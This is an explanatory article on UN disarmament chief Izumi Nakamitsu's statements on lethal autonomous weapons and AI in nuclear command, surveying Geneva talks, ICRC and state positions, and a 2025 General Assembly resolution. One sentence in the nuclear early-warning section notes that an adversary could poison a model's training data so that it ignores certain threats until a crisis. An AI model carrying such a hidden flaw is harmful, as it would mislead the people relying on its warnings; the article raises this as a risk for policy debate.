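# Izumi Nakamitsu on military AI and lethal autonomous weapons

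## Nakamitsu's office and what it can do

Izumi Nakamitsu, a Japanese official, has been the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, its most senior disarmament post, since May 2017. She has the rank of Under-Secretary-General, reports to Secretary-General António Guterres, and leads the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which is part of the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff. The office dates from 1998 and works on everything from nuclear arsenals to small arms. This includes military uses of artificial intelligence, among them autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human action. UN documents use the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Nakamitsu has pressed states to agree on binding rules for these weapons, and Guterres asked for a treaty by 2026, a deadline that states missed in Geneva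 in November. Only states can make such rules, so her role is to advise them, host them and try to persuade them.

Nakamitsu came to disarmament late, after a UN career spent mostly dealing with the aftermath of wars. Born in Tokyo in 1963, she studied law at Waseda University and foreign service at Georgetown, and she joined the UN in 1989, according to The Japan Times (2017). The UN's announcement of her appointment, *Secretary-General Appoints Izumi Nakamitsu of Japan High Representative for Disarmament Affairs*, lists early posts with the UN refugee agency in the former Yugoslavia, Turkey and northern Iraq. After working on Kofi Annan's UN reform team, she spent six years at an institute for electoral assistance in Stockholm, then taught international relations at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo. From 2008 she ran the UN peacekeeping department's division for policy, evaluation and training,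 and from 2012 its division for Asia and the Middle East. In 2014 she moved to the UN Development Programme to head its crisis response unit, and in 2016 and 2017 she also advised on the follow-up to a UN summit on refugees and migrants. None of these posts was in arms control or technology.

Guterres announced Nakamitsu's appointment on 29 March 2017, as successor to Kim Won-soo of South Korea. She took up the post on 1 May, according to *Izumi Nakamitsu*, a biography from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. She still held it on 30 November 2026, when she was photographed at a press conference at UN headquarters. The photograph's caption in *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition* (2026), a Jiji Press report, gives her title. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council had not settled on a successor by 4 December, according to ABC News'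 *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The Secretary-General fills her post, so whether she keeps it probably depends on his successor.

### How the office works

Much of Nakamitsu's job is talking to states. Every October she addresses the opening of the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, and briefs the Security Council when it takes up a subject in her field. UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2025)* (2025) lists two such briefings in the first half of that year, both on resolution 2118 on Syria's chemical weapons.

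Once states have decided to meet, Nakamitsu's staff at UNODA keep the meetings running. In his Agenda for Disarmament, *Securing Our Common Future* (United Nations, 2018), Guterres explained that most large treaties with strict verification rules have their own organisations. UNODA provides expertise and technical support for many other arrangements, including many that are not legally binding.

The staff also draft the Secretary-General's annual report to the General Assembly on developments in science and technology and what they could mean for security and disarmament. The United Nations' *Action 27(e)*, a web page that tracks one of the commitments in the 2024 Pact for the Future, names UNODA as the body that prepares the report. It goes out under the Secretary-General's name, as the 2025 edition did. The report may be the main briefing that a delegation without technical advisers gets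 before a debate, so the drafters have some influence even though nobody votes on the text.

The office also brings people together, sometimes for practical training. In 2026 it joined the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research body within the UN, to teach 37 newly arrived delegates how Geneva's disarmament institutions work. Khotcholava (2026) describes the course in *UNIDIR and UNODA equip diplomats to navigate a changing disarmament landscape*.

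Nakamitsu cannot vote in any of these bodies or table a resolution (put a draft forward for adoption), while states do both. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records the sponsors and the votes. Egypt, for instance, sponsored a text on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, which the committee adopted by 171 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions. She also cannot make a state do anything after the vote. Even Guterres, her superior, wrote in the foreword to his Agenda that he did not mean to "impose any specific measures" on member states.

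### The youth forum

Nakamitsu can still get some of her ideas carried out within these limits. In October 2024 she suggested to the First Committee that the UN hold a disarmament forum for young people, which required only money and a room, not a resolution. South Korea paid for it, and the first Youth4Disarmament Forum met at UN headquarters on 16 and 17 October 2025, with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as partners, according to an announcement by Youth4Disarmament, UNODA's youth programme. The programme began in 2019, a year after Guterres told the office to set up a platform for young people.

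The theme was nuclear weapons and emerging technologies, so AI came up throughout. During the preparations, one group of participants worried that AI in nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and systems states use to monitor, authorise and launch nuclear weapons) would leave less time for decisions. They proposed better training for operators or several layers of human oversight. Another group wanted consultations to settle what "meaningful human control" requires in practice, according to Youth4Disarmament's account of the session. At the Forum itself, UNODA reported, the opening meeting again covered AI in nuclear command, and an expert panel discussed how AI and information technology could upset nuclear stability. A presentation of the draft findings at a side event listed the lack of AI governance among the main problems.

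The participants wrote an outcome document, which the organisers planned to circulate to First Committee delegations that December. The document carries little weight, and a disclaimer at the top attributes its views to the participants and notes that they do not necessarily reflect those of the UN, UNODA or the member states. Nakamitsu had larger hopes for the event. In her opening speech, *Remarks at the United Nations Youth4Disarmament Forum*, Nakamitsu (2025) proposed holding it every other year and pointed out that the First Committee was debating the same themes that month. The Forum brought the subject to diplomats' attention, which is roughly as much as convening can achieve, and there is no sign that any delegation changed its position as a result.

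### "The same for less"

It also depended on a donor, and her regular budget is shrinking. A week before the Forum, Nakamitsu (2025), in *Remarks to the Opening of the 80th Session of the First Committee*, told delegates that UNODA had made "very difficult decisions" about how to use its reduced funds and staff. The UN as a whole was short of cash, and Guterres had begun a reform called UN80 to streamline its operations and the tasks that states assign to it. Nakamitsu said the Secretariat could not deliver "the same for less" and asked states to check any new mandate against the resources available. She also put world military spending in 2024 at $2.7 trillion.

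The warning matters for autonomous weapons because more negotiating days, another round of consultations or a further report would all need staff. States that vote for these without paying for them may get less than they asked for. Nakamitsu gave no figure for the cuts to her own office, so it is hard to judge how much less.

### Consensus in Geneva, majority in New York

States have two main places at the UN in which to write rules on autonomous weapons, and these work very differently.

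One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties meet in Geneva. Its Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. An advocate's blog post, *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, concludes that the CCW cannot produce an agreement under these rules while relations between the major powers are so bad, and that states should move to the General Assembly.

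The General Assembly, in New York, decides by majority. The First Committee votes on drafts, the full Assembly votes on what the committee sends up, and no state has a veto. The resulting resolutions do not oblige states to do anything about their weapons, but a majority can open negotiations on a treaty or adopt a treaty text that has stalled elsewhere. In March 2013, for example, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within days the Assembly adopted the text by vote. The treaty entered into force in December 2014.

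But a treaty made this way binds only the states that join it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also came out of negotiations that the General Assembly had started by majority, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. When its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, the Hiroshima survivor Setsuko Thurlow was still urging delegates not to rest until every nation had joined. People disagree over forums because they make different guesses about whether the militarily powerful states will eventually accept a limit, if the text is mild enough. Those who think they will have reason to stay in Geneva, where these states' agreement would count for most, while those who expect them to keep blocking have reason to try New York and hope that a treaty without them still changes what they do.

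Guterres leaned cautiously towards the second view in 2018. In the Agenda he wrote that consensus had become harder to reach, that states were turning to majority votes to get past "persistent paralysis", and that disarmament institutions were working with "archaic rules". He thought processes started by a majority in the General Assembly could be a solution if states kept the means to protect their national security, but he did not explain how to combine the two.

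### What the 2018 Agenda promised

Nakamitsu's office published *Securing Our Common Future* in May 2018, a year into her tenure. Most of it concerns older weapons, but a few pages discuss autonomous weapons and cover most of the points states still argue about.

Guterres first discussed predictability. He noted that weapons have long been automated, citing the V-1 flying bomb and the landmine, but said that international law constrains the use of such weapons and people know what they will do. An autonomous weapon might take actions that nobody expected or could explain. He granted that better technology could make some weapons more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, but he thought machines were far from able to make the judgements that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires: telling civilians from combatants, weighing civilian harm against military advantage,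 and taking precautions.

That argument could stop applying as machines improve. The Agenda also reports the argument that no machine could ever comply, however good it became, because the law presupposes a human being who judges and can answer for the judgement. Guterres attributed this argument to others and did not quite adopt it. He also recorded that some governments wanted a ban in advance, while others thought existing law was enough. All seemed to accept some human oversight as a minimum. He advised states to show restraint with any weapon whose legality was in doubt until they agreed on more.

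Guterres then made a modest promise to support states in working out new measures, including "political or legally binding arrangements", so that humans would always remain in control of the use of force. A political arrangement could be a non-binding declaration. He seems to have gone further in his speech launching the Agenda. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, quoted him as offering help with "legally binding arrangements" and understood him to favour a prohibition.

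UNODA's own assignment was narrower still. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check, before they adopt a new weapon, whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Guterres asked the office to work with UNIDIR to organise an informal process for states to compare how they carry out these reviews. This matters because a government that considers existing law sufficient relies heavily on such reviews, and other governments have little way of knowing how thorough they are. The process would give UNODA no right to see a review or question its result. UNIDIR was to supply studies and host discussions on new technologies, and Guterres kept the contacts with scientists and industry for himself.

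The plan also depended on states volunteering to help carry it out. They could sign up as "champions" or "supporters" of particular actions, with political or financial commitments, on the plan's web page, the United Nations' *Securing our common future, An Agenda for Disarmament*. The page lists its last update as 5 November 2021, so it is a poor guide to what became of those commitments.

### Whose words are they?

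Because Nakamitsu works for Guterres, her speeches mix her own words with his, and press reports do not always separate the two. The best-known lines on autonomous weapons are his. He called for a legally binding instrument by 2026 in a report that the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* summarised. The statement that "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines is a moral line" comes from the same report and, in almost the same words, from his joint appeal with the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which the ICRC published. Nakamitsu may well share these positions, but her repeating them is weak evidence that she does, since an Under-Secretary-General could hardly contradict the Secretary-General in public.

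Remarks by her deputy, Adedeji Ebo, can also be confused with Nakamitsu's, because UNODA lists their speeches together. On 12 May 2025, Ebo gave the welcoming remarks at informal consultations on autonomous weapons while Nakamitsu opened a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Ebo spoke for the office, so those remarks can't be quoted as hers. The same applies to the First Committee's annual exchange with the High Representative on 21 October 2025. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 11th plenary meeting* (2025) records the chair saying that she was "represented today by her Deputy". The video message she sent to the Group of Governmental Experts in March 2025 does count as hers, although she was not in the room.

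Reports are harder to attribute. Her staff may draft a text that Guterres then signs, and outsiders can't tell which sentences began with her. It is safest to credit those reports to Guterres, and to treat as hers only what she said or wrote under her own name without attributing it to someone else. Within two sentences of her October 2025 First Committee speech, she said for herself that states must preserve human judgement and control in the use of force, and credited to the Secretary-General the view that technologies must serve humanity, "not the other way around".

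## Her case against weapons that select targets without human control

Nakamitsu's speeches on autonomous weapons are short, and she spends more of them stating conclusions than arguing for them. She holds that people must keep judgement and control over the use of force, and that states should agree on concrete limits. She gives her reasons in single sentences on different occasions, so a complete argument requires added steps from Guterres, whose policy she represents, and from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has argued for limits in far more detail.

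### Her wording in 2025 and 2026

Only a few sentences of Nakamitsu's speech opening the First Committee on 8 October 2025 dealt with AI. She warned that technology was "far outpacing governance efforts" and that recent conflicts had become "alarming testing grounds for AI applications". She said little about autonomous weapons beyond her line about preserving human judgement and control. She welcomed the year's progress and hoped that the Group of Governmental Experts would produce "ambitious elements on concrete regulations", but she did not ask for a ban or a treaty.

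On 2 March 2026 she was more direct in a video message to the Group, which was starting the last year of its mandate. She said human judgement and control "must be retained in every use of force", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In October the wording had been "the use of force". Taken literally, the added "every" makes the demand much stricter, because a gun that fires at ten missiles after one activation uses force ten times. This time she also mentioned Guterres's repeated calls for a treaty and said the Group's draft could form the basis for negotiating one.

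A single word is weak evidence here, since only the second audience had met specifically to discuss autonomous weapons. The phrase "human judgment and control" appears on both occasions, and states later argued over that exact phrase.

She gave an interview on the subject on 21 September 2026. The introduction to Newsweek Japan's *AIは戦争をどう変えるのか* ("How will AI change war?"), published on 13 October, describes her as deeply alarmed that these technologies are advancing just as great-power rivalry makes the world less secure. This is the magazine's paraphrase, but it is consistent with her October 2025 speech, in which she also discussed rapid technological change alongside worsening conflict.

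### The legal argument

International humanitarian law requires an attacker to judge, for example, who is a civilian and how much harm is acceptable. These judgements depend on the circumstances, and a person has to make them and answer for them. An autonomous weapon may strike hours after activation, in circumstances that nobody has judged, so people must keep enough control over the weapon for their judgement to cover what it actually hits.

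Nakamitsu has given only the outline of this argument. In her March message she praised the Group for its work on the means "needed to ensure IHL compliance and accountability" (IHL is international humanitarian law). Others have supplied the detailed reasoning. At the Group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September, Panama's delegate argued that without human control it would be hard to determine who is legally responsible when a weapon's operation leads to a war crime, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives an example of how circumstances change. An army borrows a civilian bus to move soldiers, which makes the bus a lawful target, and then gives it back. A weapon that recognises the bus by its shape would not detect that it was no longer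 a lawful target.

Russia's answer is that existing law already covers all this. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that at a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. He accepted that human control matters, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. Turkey took a similar position on 4 September, when its delegate stated for the record, according to a United Nations transcript, that the wording on control and human judgement in the Group's text set no legal standard beyond existing law.

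This reply is stronger than campaigners tend to admit. The ICRC itself told the Group that existing rules already create a duty to control a weapon's effects, but do not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. If so, the legal argument is evidence that states interpret the same law differently, not that there is a gap in the law. Russia's position would leave each state to its own interpretation. Austria warned at the preparatory meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which seems a better reason for new rules, though it supports a shared standard more than a ban.

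A shared standard would have to settle how much control is enough, and at the final session states were far apart on that:

- Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. That seemed to require constant control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy.
- Israel's delegate said people could exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision.
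- The ICRC wanted people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each specific attack.

The word order became part of this dispute. Israel disliked "human judgement and control" because it might suggest that someone must control the system continuously, and it welcomed the Chair's switch to "control and human judgment". Bonnie Docherty told the session, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that the organization wanted "human" attached to both words. By the last day, the draft used the new order instead of Nakamitsu's own phrase. Her "every use of force" is compatible with the ICRC's view if "use" means an attack, but goes well beyond what the ICRC asks for if it means each shot. She didn't specify which she meant in either of her speeches.

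### The ethical argument

Nakamitsu argues that only someone who understands what it means to kill, and who can bear responsibility for it, may decide that a person should die. Because a machine can do neither, she concludes that no machine should make that decision, however accurate it becomes.

Nakamitsu has barely made this case in her own name. In March she spoke of keeping technology in warfare consistent with the "humanitarian imperative", and in October 2025 she quoted Guterres on technology serving humanity. Starker language comes from Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric. They renewed their joint appeal on 25 August 2026, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

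An obvious objection is that machines may make fewer mistakes than frightened or tired soldiers. Russia's delegate said in September that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm. If that is true, keeping machines out of targeting decisions would lead to more civilian deaths, and a moral rule requiring it would need a very good defence.

Russia offered no figures, and there is reason to doubt that anyone could produce reliable ones. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box IV* (2026) that realistic simulations can indicate how simple, deterministic weapons will behave but cannot reliably test more complex systems. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender may look to a sensor much like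 one who is still fighting.

But these answers depend on error rates, so better sensors and software could invalidate them. The moral premise would hold even if the machine never made a mistake, though it persuades mainly people who already accept it and will not persuade a government that counts only lives saved.

The premise also fared poorly in the drafting. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft that the Group discussed in March, included "due regard for ethical considerations" in a measure on the chain of command. The final report does not mention ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening widely supported provisions.

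### The security argument

Nakamitsu has said more in her own words about security. In October 2025 she told the First Committee that current wars had sped up the development and spread of armed drones, "from greater integration of autonomy to dramatically lower costs". She added that the rules for technologies with both civilian and military uses often fail to manage how fast those technologies spread. In March she warned of the many risks of leaving autonomous weapons unregulated. Together, her remarks suggest that governments should set limits before these weapons are everywhere, because they are getting cheaper and spreading faster than governments make rules.

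She left out two further steps. The first concerns escalation. If both sides field weapons that react within seconds, a malfunction could set off an exchange of fire before any commander realizes it was a malfunction. The second concerns who ends up with the weapons. The ICRC points out that armed groups could acquire or modify autonomous weapons built to attack people, and that criminals, terrorists and police forces might use them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

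Speed is also the best argument for autonomy, as Singapore's delegate showed with a hypothetical air-defence system. Threats arrive within seconds, too fast for a human operator to intervene meaningfully, so requiring a person to approve each shot would leave the defender unable to fire in time. The worry about escalation therefore supports limits on where such weapons operate and what they may attack, but gives little support to a general rule of human approval.

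States can do most about armed groups by controlling supply. Under a paragraph in the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. This was the most direct remedy for the spread of these weapons, the danger Nakamitsu has described most concretely. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted the lack of any mention of transfers and diversion.

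### Biased data and gender

Target-recognition software learns from data, and if the data represent some groups badly, its mistakes will affect those groups. Nakamitsu has said little about this. In October 2025 she mentioned gender only when discussing women's "full, equal, meaningful and effective participation" in disarmament talks, and her March message covered neither gender nor data.

The argument about algorithmic bias comes from others. Stop Killer Robots told the Group on 4 March 2026 that designers can reduce such bias but not eliminate it, and that weapons built on biased systems would reproduce racism, sexism and ableism with lethal results. The campaign considers this a key reason to ban all weapons that target people. The December draft was milder. Under it, states "should" prevent and mitigate unintended bias as far as possible, including in data sets, and do the same for automation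 bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine's output too readily. Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the references to bias, and did not include them in its list of what the final report had lost.

### Whether the definition is too unsettled

Turkey doubts that autonomous weapons are defined clearly enough to ban. Its delegate said the Group's characterization of them was only descriptive and could change later, and that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

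The characterization that the Group agreed in September covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target with lethal effect without its operator intervening. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari called this wording a mixed success. Earlier drafts had required "functionally integrated" components, which excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. Sari argues that the looser wording could cover parts of a whole network of sensors and computers, in combinations that change from one attack to the next. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon. In den Bosch maintained that the new words meant the same as the old ones.

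He also recorded how the Group understood the rest of the characterization. A system is judged by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It still falls within the characterization if people give it only a class of targets and it selects the individual ones. If the people planning the attack have themselves identified a particular formation, the system seems to fall outside.

These difficulties are real, but they concern borderline cases. A missile battery's weather data may be hard to classify, but a drone that searches for people and kills them is a clear case. The objection also weakened in September 2026, when states that oppose a treaty, including Russia and Turkey, joined the consensus on a working description.

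### Two tiers, and three ways to divide them

Nearly everyone who wants new rules supports the two-tier approach. The first tier covers autonomous weapons that no state may use in any circumstances. The second covers all other autonomous weapons, which states may use under conditions such as limits on area, duration and targets. A joint paper by a group of states, published by the CCW (2025), describes the rolling text as prohibiting some types and restricting the design and use of others. The disagreement is over the test for placing a weapon in the first tier.

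Guterres would prohibit systems that work without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and would regulate the rest. If a system must meet both conditions to be banned, a weapon without human control would escape the ban as long as someone could show a lawful use for it. In her March message, Nakamitsu described his call as a ban on systems "operating without human control" and left out the second condition. That would make the ban considerably wider, though she may only have been shortening his wording.

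The ICRC would also ban any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. It would restrict the others to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A bus or a bridge can become a military objective through its use or location, but it can stop being one before the weapon arrives.

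The December rolling text has five parts: a characterization of the weapons; a reminder that humanitarian law applies; prohibitions and measures of control; steps to take during a weapon's life cycle, such as testing and legal review; and accountability. Its prohibitions cover weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires, and attacks on civilians. These largely restate existing law, which helps explain why Russia could accept them. Under the measures of control, states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, prevent the system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, and be able to deactivate it in time.

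In its January *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch pointed out a gap between these two groups of rules, because the draft called for human control without making clear that a weapon lacking it is prohibited. Guterres's central condition was therefore missing from the first tier. In September, states still disagreed about how firm the second tier was. The ICRC insisted that all the measures were necessary, while Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The final report also omits earlier references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, though In den Bosch said it still requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

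### An illustration with three weapons

The table applies each formula to three imaginary weapons. It is an illustration, and no UN body has classified them this way.

| Weapon | Secretary-General's formula | ICRC's position | The Group's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Regulate, if the crew keeps control | Allow, with limits | Regulate |
| Drone that hunts vehicles by sensor profile in a city | Ban if it lacks human control and cannot comply with the law; otherwise regulate | Allow only against vehicles that are military by nature; ban if its effects are unpredictable | Ban if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects; otherwise regulate |
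| System that targets people | Same test as for the drone | Ban | Same test as for the drone |

The gun is the easy case because none of the formulas would stop the navy from using it, unless "every use of force" means that a sailor must approve each burst. The gun is meant to hit missiles, but it probably meets the Group's characterization because it could also bring down a crewed aircraft and kill people. However, missiles are military targets by nature, and the crew decides when to switch the gun on and can switch it off.

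If the drone's target profile matches only tanks, it satisfies the ICRC's limit on targets, although attacking a tank beside an apartment block still raises the question of proportionality. If the profile matches trucks, the ICRC would forbid the mission, since a truck may be carrying ammunition or food. The Group's text has no such limit. Earlier drafts restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC asked unsuccessfully for that restriction to be restored. Under the Group's text, a commander could send the drone after trucks by arguing that a small area and a short flight make its effects predictable enough. If officers had picked out a particular convoy beforehand, the drone might not count as an autonomous weapon.

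The formulas differ most on systems that target people. The ICRC would ban them outright, and *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed that call on 3 December. Under the Group's text, a state could keep such a system if the state judged that soldiers could use it lawfully, for instance in a fenced border zone that civilians never enter. Guterres's formula would also allow the system if someone remained in control, even though he has called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line. In March, Nakamitsu repeated his formula and did not ask for a separate ban on weapons that target people.

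## Her views on nuclear command and other military uses of AI

Armed forces use AI for much more than firing weapons. It can sort satellite data, suggest targets or plan supplies, and in nuclear command it could help a leader judge whether an attack has begun. In these cases a person still gives the order, so most governments can easily agree with Nakamitsu that humans must stay in charge. But software can determine much of a decision before that person sees it.

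### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command starts with early warning. Satellites and radars scan for missile launches, and software and operators have to distinguish these from harmless events. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information.

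In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was an error, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm.

A model that learns from examples also has no data from a real nuclear attack to train on. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, warns that a system may do well in simulations but struggle in actual operations. An adversary could also poison the training data, for instance to make the system ignore certain threats, and the tampering might stay hidden until a crisis.

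Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an attack comes on one day in 100,000, and that the system detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000. Over 100,000 days it would raise about one true alarm and ten false ones, so any single alarm would have only a 9% chance of being real. If a second sensor had the same error rates, its mistakes were independent of the first one's, and both reported an attack, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the attack was real.

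Using AI to analyze the data could undo that protection without anyone noticing. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw could produce both alarms. The leader would see two confirmations, but the second would add almost no evidence.

AI might also advise leaders on what an adversary intends and how to respond. RSIS points out that automation bias is a danger here too, since a model's recommendations can look more objective than a colleague's. Slovic and Lin add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information and speed up escalation.

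AI could give leaders more or less time to make nuclear decisions. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Faster analysis could, for example, give a president a few more minutes to think, but that time would be lost if advisers also expected a faster answer or if the other side sped up too.

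Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own would be the most dangerous use of AI, since nobody could then do what Petrov did. It is also the use governments most readily reject, so the earlier stages probably deserve more attention. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for all countries with nuclear weapons to review their safeguards with AI in mind, because they have already begun to integrate it.

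### Her answer in April 2026

Nakamitsu took a question on this at a press conference in New York on 24 April 2026, three days before states met to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty, in force since 1970, is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and to promote disarmament.

United Nations' *Press Conference* (2026) is a 43-minute recording, and the extracts in UNifeed's *UN / NON-PROLIFERATION NUCLEAR WEAPONS* (2026) focus on the treaty. Nakamitsu did not expect ambitious disarmament commitments. She hoped that a "shared sentiment of crisis" would get states to engage with each other, and said that the disarmament gains made since the late Cold War were now "one by one, gone".

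In IPS's *'Significant Stress' as UN Prepares for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Conference* (2026), Nakamitsu said that states were beginning to discuss AI in nuclear command "on different platforms", with more consultations due in Geneva that year. She also saw growing awareness that "obviously humans have to retain oversight" in nuclear command and control.

Oversight is a modest request, because a person can oversee a system without deciding anything, just by watching it and being able to step in. In March she had asked for more: human "judgement and control" in every use of force. She was answering a reporter aloud, so her choice of word may mean little, but she also named no specific measure that nuclear-armed states should take.

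According to IPS, she warned more broadly that the more states have nuclear weapons, the greater the risk that one will use them by error or miscalculation, and she wanted the conference to focus on preventing their use. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed declaration. UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) reports that she and the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, faced the press at nine that evening.

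### The General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command

The General Assembly had already gone further than Nakamitsu did in April. On 1 December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first on the subject. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The preamble lists the dangers, including shorter response times, intrusion by outsiders, and "hallucinations", false outputs that a model presents as fact.

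The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the text.

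Their reasons varied. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected in their *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The resolution mentions benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but not for nuclear forces, such as more reliable warning. According to RSIS, Russia thought it was too early for the Assembly to take up the subject because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed it among themselves. Pakistan said the resolution overlooked AI risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose. Japan also abstained, citing the balance between opportunity and risk, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

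None of these governments defended letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated a commitment to human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This wording is broader than what Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It seems to include early warning, since early warning informs that decision. However, each government judges for itself which actions are critical, and outsiders can't check.

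The agreement among countries on nuclear command covers human control of the final decision, and is much weaker on the systems that feed into it. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, said in Beijing on 30 June 2026 that countries broadly agree AI should be kept strictly out of nuclear command. This overstates the agreement, since governments that voted against a resolution because it neglected AI's benefits have not agreed to keep AI out entirely.

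### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Nakamitsu has a formal role in commemorating the atomic bombings of August 1945. At the eightieth anniversary in Hiroshima, she read out Guterres's message. The bombings matter to her office's work because they show what nuclear weapons do to a city, and survivors have spent decades making sure diplomats know it.

Comparing nuclear weapons with AI is useful up to a point. In 1945 governments built and used the atomic bomb before there were any international rules for it, and the rivalry that followed made such rules harder to negotiate. Rival states are also developing military AI. If states agree on rules only after a disaster, those rules will come too late for its victims.

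But Hiroshima is an awkward example for advocates of human control, because people chose the target, approved the mission and released the bomb. Human control can prevent a war that starts with a software error, but it doesn't stop a leader who decides to use nuclear weapons. Zimbabwe (2025) made a related point after voting for the nuclear command resolution, insisting that its support was not "a license for any use or threat of use" of these weapons.

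The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak on enforcement. A nuclear bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which is hard to produce and which inspectors can measure. Anyone can copy software, and much of the relevant AI comes from companies with mostly civilian customers. Inspectors enforcing an AI treaty would have nothing comparable to warheads to count.

### Targeting advice, intelligence and logistics

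Much military AI is not itself a weapon. A program may search drone footage for vehicles, recommend targets to an officer or predict which spare parts a brigade will need. The first two uses can lead directly to an attack, while an error in the third would more often leave a unit short of parts.

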